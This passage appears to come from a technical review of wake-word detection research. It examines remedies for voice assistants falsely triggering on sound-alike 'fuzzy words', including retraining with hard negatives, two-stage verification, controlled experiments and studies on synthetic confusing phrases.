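| Apple HomePod | 87.5% | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| Baidu | 68.8% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Xiaomi | 65.7% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| AliGenie | 61.8% | 82.6% | 98.8% |
| Tencent | 60.7% | 83.3% | 98.8% |

The percentages in five of the rows cannot come from the published lists alone. For example, 87.5% of the HomePod's 52 fuzzy words would be 45.5 words, which is not a whole number. Xiaomi's figure does fit, since 71 of its 108 words, or 65.7%, are words with "ai".

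These shares show how many fuzzy words the screen would catch, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many ordinary words it would also send on. Readers need that number to judge the remedy, because a screen that sent on every sound would catch 100% of fuzzy words. The number could be large. If the screen looked for K or S separately, it would send on nearly every English sentence. If it looked for the two together, it would still send on "next", "box" and "thanks". In Mandarin, "ai" occurs in very common words such as "zài" (at) and "lái" (come). A tester could estimate the number from conversation transcripts and a pronouncing dictionary, without playing any audio.

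If the larger recogniser runs in the cloud, the screen would upload ordinary speech before the detector had accepted anything. This could send out more private audio than the false triggers do now.

The proposed order is also odd. A genuine wake word contains all the decisive parts, so it would always go to the larger recogniser. The normal detector would handle only sounds that lack these parts, such as Xiaomi's 37 words without "ai", so nearly everything it accepted would be a false trigger. It would be better to run the normal detector first and send only what it accepts to the larger recogniser, as cloud verification already does.

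### Is a stronger model enough?

A larger model on the device would avoid the uploads. Kim and colleagues built a detector from part of a pretrained speech recogniser, which needs no further training. The detector averages the recogniser's internal representation of a sound and compares the result with the average for 40 recordings of the wake word. Halving the width of the recogniser's layers cut false alarms from 0.47 to 0.26 an hour but raised missed wake words from 4.51% to 6.72%.

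Even the smaller version has 12.66 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), about 40 times as many as a 320,000-parameter keyword spotter that Google DeepMind researchers used in 2025. Kim and colleagues timed their model on eight cores of a server processor, not on a smart speaker. They tested it on general speech but not on a separate set of words that resemble the wake word, so how well it resists such words is unknown.

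A model that handles speech well in general may still respond when it should stay silent. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (2026) tested gpt-realtime-mini, a general speech model, on deciding whether people were talking to it. The model answered all 158 direct requests but stayed silent for only 18.6% of the speech meant for someone else, or 516.6 false acceptances an hour. This task is harder than checking for one wake word, because some of the requests did not contain the wake word. Still, the result shows that the larger model in a two-stage design needs its own test for false acceptances.

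### Retraining an open detector

The second remedy is to add fuzzy words to the detector's training data as negative examples. These words are hard negatives, which the detector tends to accept even though they do not contain the wake word. Chen and colleagues tested this remedy on Precise, a small open-source detector from Mycroft. They also tried the open-source model TC-ResNet, but dropped it because it reached only 85.64% accuracy on their test recordings.

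For each of five wake words, researchers trained the detector Precise on public recordings, played it 498 words from a Google text-to-speech library, and retrained it with the words it had wrongly accepted. They then tested the original and retrained versions on 49,822 other words from the same library.

| Wake word | Training examples (positive / negative) | Dictionary words accepted, before → after | Wake words missed, before → after |
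|---|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | 296 / 399 | 22.89% → 0.25% | 6.85% → 5.48% |
| "Computer" | 87 / 161 | 10.04% → 0.02% | 5.00% → 0.00% |
| "Athena" | 386 / 839 | 17.67% → 1.18% | 1.04% → 1.04% |
| "Hi Xiaowen" | 380 / 693 | 11.65% → 0.20% | 2.13% → 2.13% |
| "Hi Mia" | 800 / 1,000 | 5.62% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Retraining reduced the number of dictionary words that the "Alexa" model accepted from about 11,400 to about 125, and none of the five models missed more wake words than before. Accuracy on the original test recordings improved for three models and did not change for "Hi Xiaowen" and "Hi Mia", although Chen and colleagues conclude that it improved for all five. The improvements were tiny. The percentages for "Alexa" fit a test with 73 wake words, of which the model missed five before retraining and four afterwards. Those for "Computer" fit a test with 20 wake words, of which the model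 missed one before retraining and none afterwards.

### Why the experiment does not show that fuzzy words are needed

The original "Alexa" model was trained on recordings of people saying "Alexa" and 399 negative examples of human and environmental noise. A detector can separate these two groups largely by telling words from noise. The original model accepted none of the negative test recordings, which came from the same kind of source as the negative training examples, but it accepted more than a fifth of the dictionary words.

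Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Normalise or condition?*, where they trained keyword spotters to recognise ten flight commands through a drone's microphone. A model trained only on clean speech mistook every stretch of rotor noise for a word. They write that a model cannot reject sounds it was never given as negative examples.

Any spoken words might therefore have greatly improved the "Alexa" model. If the original model accepted the same share of the small dictionary as of the large one, about 114 of the 498 words were false triggers. A random sample of spoken words would have contained the same share of hard negatives without any search. Selecting the words a detector accepts becomes worthwhile once it rarely makes mistakes. At the retrained model's rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 498 words would contain only one or two false triggers.

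The words came from the small dictionary, not from the genetic search, so the experiment does not test whether evolved words help repair a detector. It also does not test the retrained model on the 965 published fuzzy words.

The synthetic voice is another problem. The added negatives and the test words came from the same text-to-speech library, whereas the "Alexa" recordings came from a separate public collection. The retrained detector could therefore have learned to reject that library's voice, in which case it would do very well on the dictionary test but still accept the same words from a person. Playing the detector "Alexa" in the library's voice would help to check this, because rejecting the genuine wake word would show that it had learned to reject the voice.

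### A control that would tell

A fair experiment would train several copies of the same original detector for the same number of steps. Each copy after the first would receive the same number of extra words in the same mix of voices.

| Extra training examples | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows the effect of further training alone |
| Spoken words chosen at random | Shows how much any spoken negatives help |
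| Dictionary words that the detector accepted | Shows whether choosing its mistakes helps more |
| Evolved words that the detector accepted | Shows whether the genetic search adds anything |

The tester should set every copy's threshold so that it misses the same share of genuine wake words, and then compare false triggers. The test should include recordings of people as well as synthetic ones, and voices that were not in the training set. The tester should measure false triggers separately for ordinary speech and for words that sound like the wake word. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

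The tester should also run a new search on each retrained detector. Retraining changes which sounds the detector accepts, so testing it only with old triggers can make it look safer than it is. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2017) reports one round of a similar process by developers, who used a partly trained model to find negative examples in a large set of public videos and then continued training with them. This reduced missed keywords at 0.5 false alarms an hour.

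### When ordinary speech is not enough

In several studies, researchers trained detectors on plenty of ordinary speech and then added words that sound like the wake word. These studies come closer to the missing control, and their results suggest that hard negatives help more than ordinary speech alone.

In *Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained a detector for the Mandarin wake word "nǐ hǎo, mǐ yà", using 105,000 samples of ordinary speech as negative examples. When tested against ordinary speech, it missed only 0.417% of wake words at one false alarm an hour. They then added recordings of people saying 12 confusing phrases, such as the wake word without its last syllable, to the test. The detector now missed 68.60% of wake words, even with the limit loosened to 20 false alarms an hour.

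The team then made confusing phrases for training by synthesising them, joining pieces of real recordings, and covering part of the wake word with noise. Training on all three kinds reduced misses on the difficult test to 16.87% but raised them on ordinary speech from 0.417% to 3.29%. Giving the detector information about whether a recording was real or artificial lowered these figures to 9.81% and 0.523%. However, the synthetic training phrases followed the same 12 patterns as the test phrases, so the study does not show how well the detector would reject phrases that follow other patterns.

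*Training Wake Word Detection with Synthesized Speech Data on Confusion Words* (Jia, Cai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, illustrates the risk of testing on synthetic speech. It used synthetic confusing phrases for both training and testing, while all its genuine wake words came from people. The miss rate on the difficult test fell from 100% to as little as 0.083% at one false alarm an hour. The later study, which tested on people's recordings, never achieved a miss rate nearly that low. The methods differ in other ways too, but a detector that had learned to reject synthetic voices would produce the same pattern.

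Jia and colleagues also added 188,000 ordinary synthetic sentences to the confusing phrases as negative examples. The labels in their results don't match their description, but going by the description, this lowered misses on ordinary speech from 1.002% to 0.751%, and on the difficult test from 0.668% to 0.459%. The study did not try the ordinary sentences without the confusing phrases, a comparison FakeWake also lacks.

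### Hard negatives in 2025 and 2026

The closest published control comes from Google DeepMind. In *GraphemeAug*, Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025) trained a baseline detector for "Hey Google" on 195 million positive and 195 million negative examples, all in synthetic speech modelled on real speakers. For comparison, they replaced 10% of the negatives with misspellings of the wake word, such as "Hey Poogle" and "Rey Gougle", which kept the overall proportion of negatives the same.

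They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random wake word scores higher than a random negative. The table shows 1 − AUC, the share of wake-word and negative pairs that the detector ranks wrongly.

| Negative examples added | Ordinary speech | Three-letter changes, synthetic | Confusing phrases spoken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| One-letter changes | 0.39% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
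| Three-letter changes | 0.37% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Natural confusing phrases | 0.43% | 8.3% | 1.0% |

Even huge numbers of ordinary spoken negatives worked less well than a mixture that included near-copies. The benefit also carried over from synthetic misspellings to phrases spoken by people. But the near-copies brought no improvement on ordinary speech. FakeWake's final test consisted mostly of ordinary dictionary words, so its large gain there probably came from adding spoken words of any kind.

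Training on natural confusing phrases worked well on recordings of those phrases but more than doubled the errors on invented ones. A tester who collects only real words may therefore leave a detector open to the kind of word an evolutionary search finds. Using 10,000 different misspellings instead of ten also reduced ranking errors by 58%. Zhang and colleagues average over all thresholds, so their figures do not show how many wake words a detector would miss at the strict threshold a product would use.

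*LLM-Synth4KWS* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study, suggests why this matters. The researchers worked on detectors that let users choose their own keyword. They had a language model list 100 words for each of 20 English vowels, synthesised the words in many voices, and used them for half of the training. Ranking errors among words with similar vowels fell by 11.3%, from 0.915% to 0.812%. But when the threshold was strict enough to keep false acceptances below 1%, the new model missed slightly more keywords than the old one.

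Wake-word detectors need a very low false-accept rate, because one that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly accepts 1% of them would trigger 360 times an hour. Zhu and colleagues suspect that synthetic speech made their model less confident about real voices. Results also got worse for the vowel group that includes "three" and "tree", perhaps because the synthetic voice pronounced the two words almost identically while training forced the model to separate them.

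The same could happen with fuzzy words. If a tester adds "alecksa" as a negative example, the detector learns to reject a sound that people would accept as "Alexa". Zhang and colleagues warn that near-identical negatives can make the detector miss more wake words. The tester should set a minimum dissimilarity from the wake word for these training examples and have people listen to the closest ones.

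Lin and colleagues give more recent figures for ordinary negatives, though for drone commands rather than wake words. When people talked nearby, one of their models fired 143 times an hour and another 132 times. Adding everyday sounds and overlapping non-command words to the training data reduced these rates to 66 and 98, but the second model lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Some firings may have been correct, because the nearby speech contained command words. Single non-command words set off the first model more often after the change, on 6.2% of tests instead of 3.8%.

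### Other remedies

A maker can also choose a wake word that is harder to imitate. The two-word phrases "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri" had fewer triggers than "Alexa" in the searches by Schönherr and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Some devices, including Xiaomi's, let users choose their own wake word, and Chen and colleagues warn that a common word could make false triggers more frequent. Lin and colleagues recommend adding a wake word to their drone because better training did not stop nearby speech from triggering its short commands.

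Cloud verification requires no change to the device, but in the 2020 tests the cloud models accepted many of the same false triggers. The maker can also retrain the cloud model with hard negatives, and should test it together with the model on the device.

Unlike retraining on fuzzy words, checks after transcription can catch activations that contain the wake word but were not meant for the assistant. The check by Saraswat and colleagues also learns from how the user responds. If the user cancels the request or says "stop", the system stores a description of the conditions as a likely false activation. If the user repeats a request that the system suppressed, it stores the description as a likely intended activation. It adds these descriptions to the instructions for the language model that makes later decisions.

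| Threshold | System | Unintentional activations stopped | Genuine requests suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Without feedback | 55.31% | 20.95% |
| 0.85 | With feedback | 43.16% | 6.82% |
| 0.90 | Without feedback | 25.44% | 10.85% |
| 0.90 | With feedback | 40.72% | 6.51% |

The genuine requests in this table are the 2,258 recordings with problems such as background noise or unclear pronunciation. At a threshold of 0.85, feedback made the system stop fewer unintentional activations but also suppress far fewer genuine requests. At 0.90, feedback improved both figures. These results include some of the interactions the system had used to build its stored descriptions, so they probably overstate the gain. Even with feedback, the check let through more than half of the unintentional activations at both thresholds.
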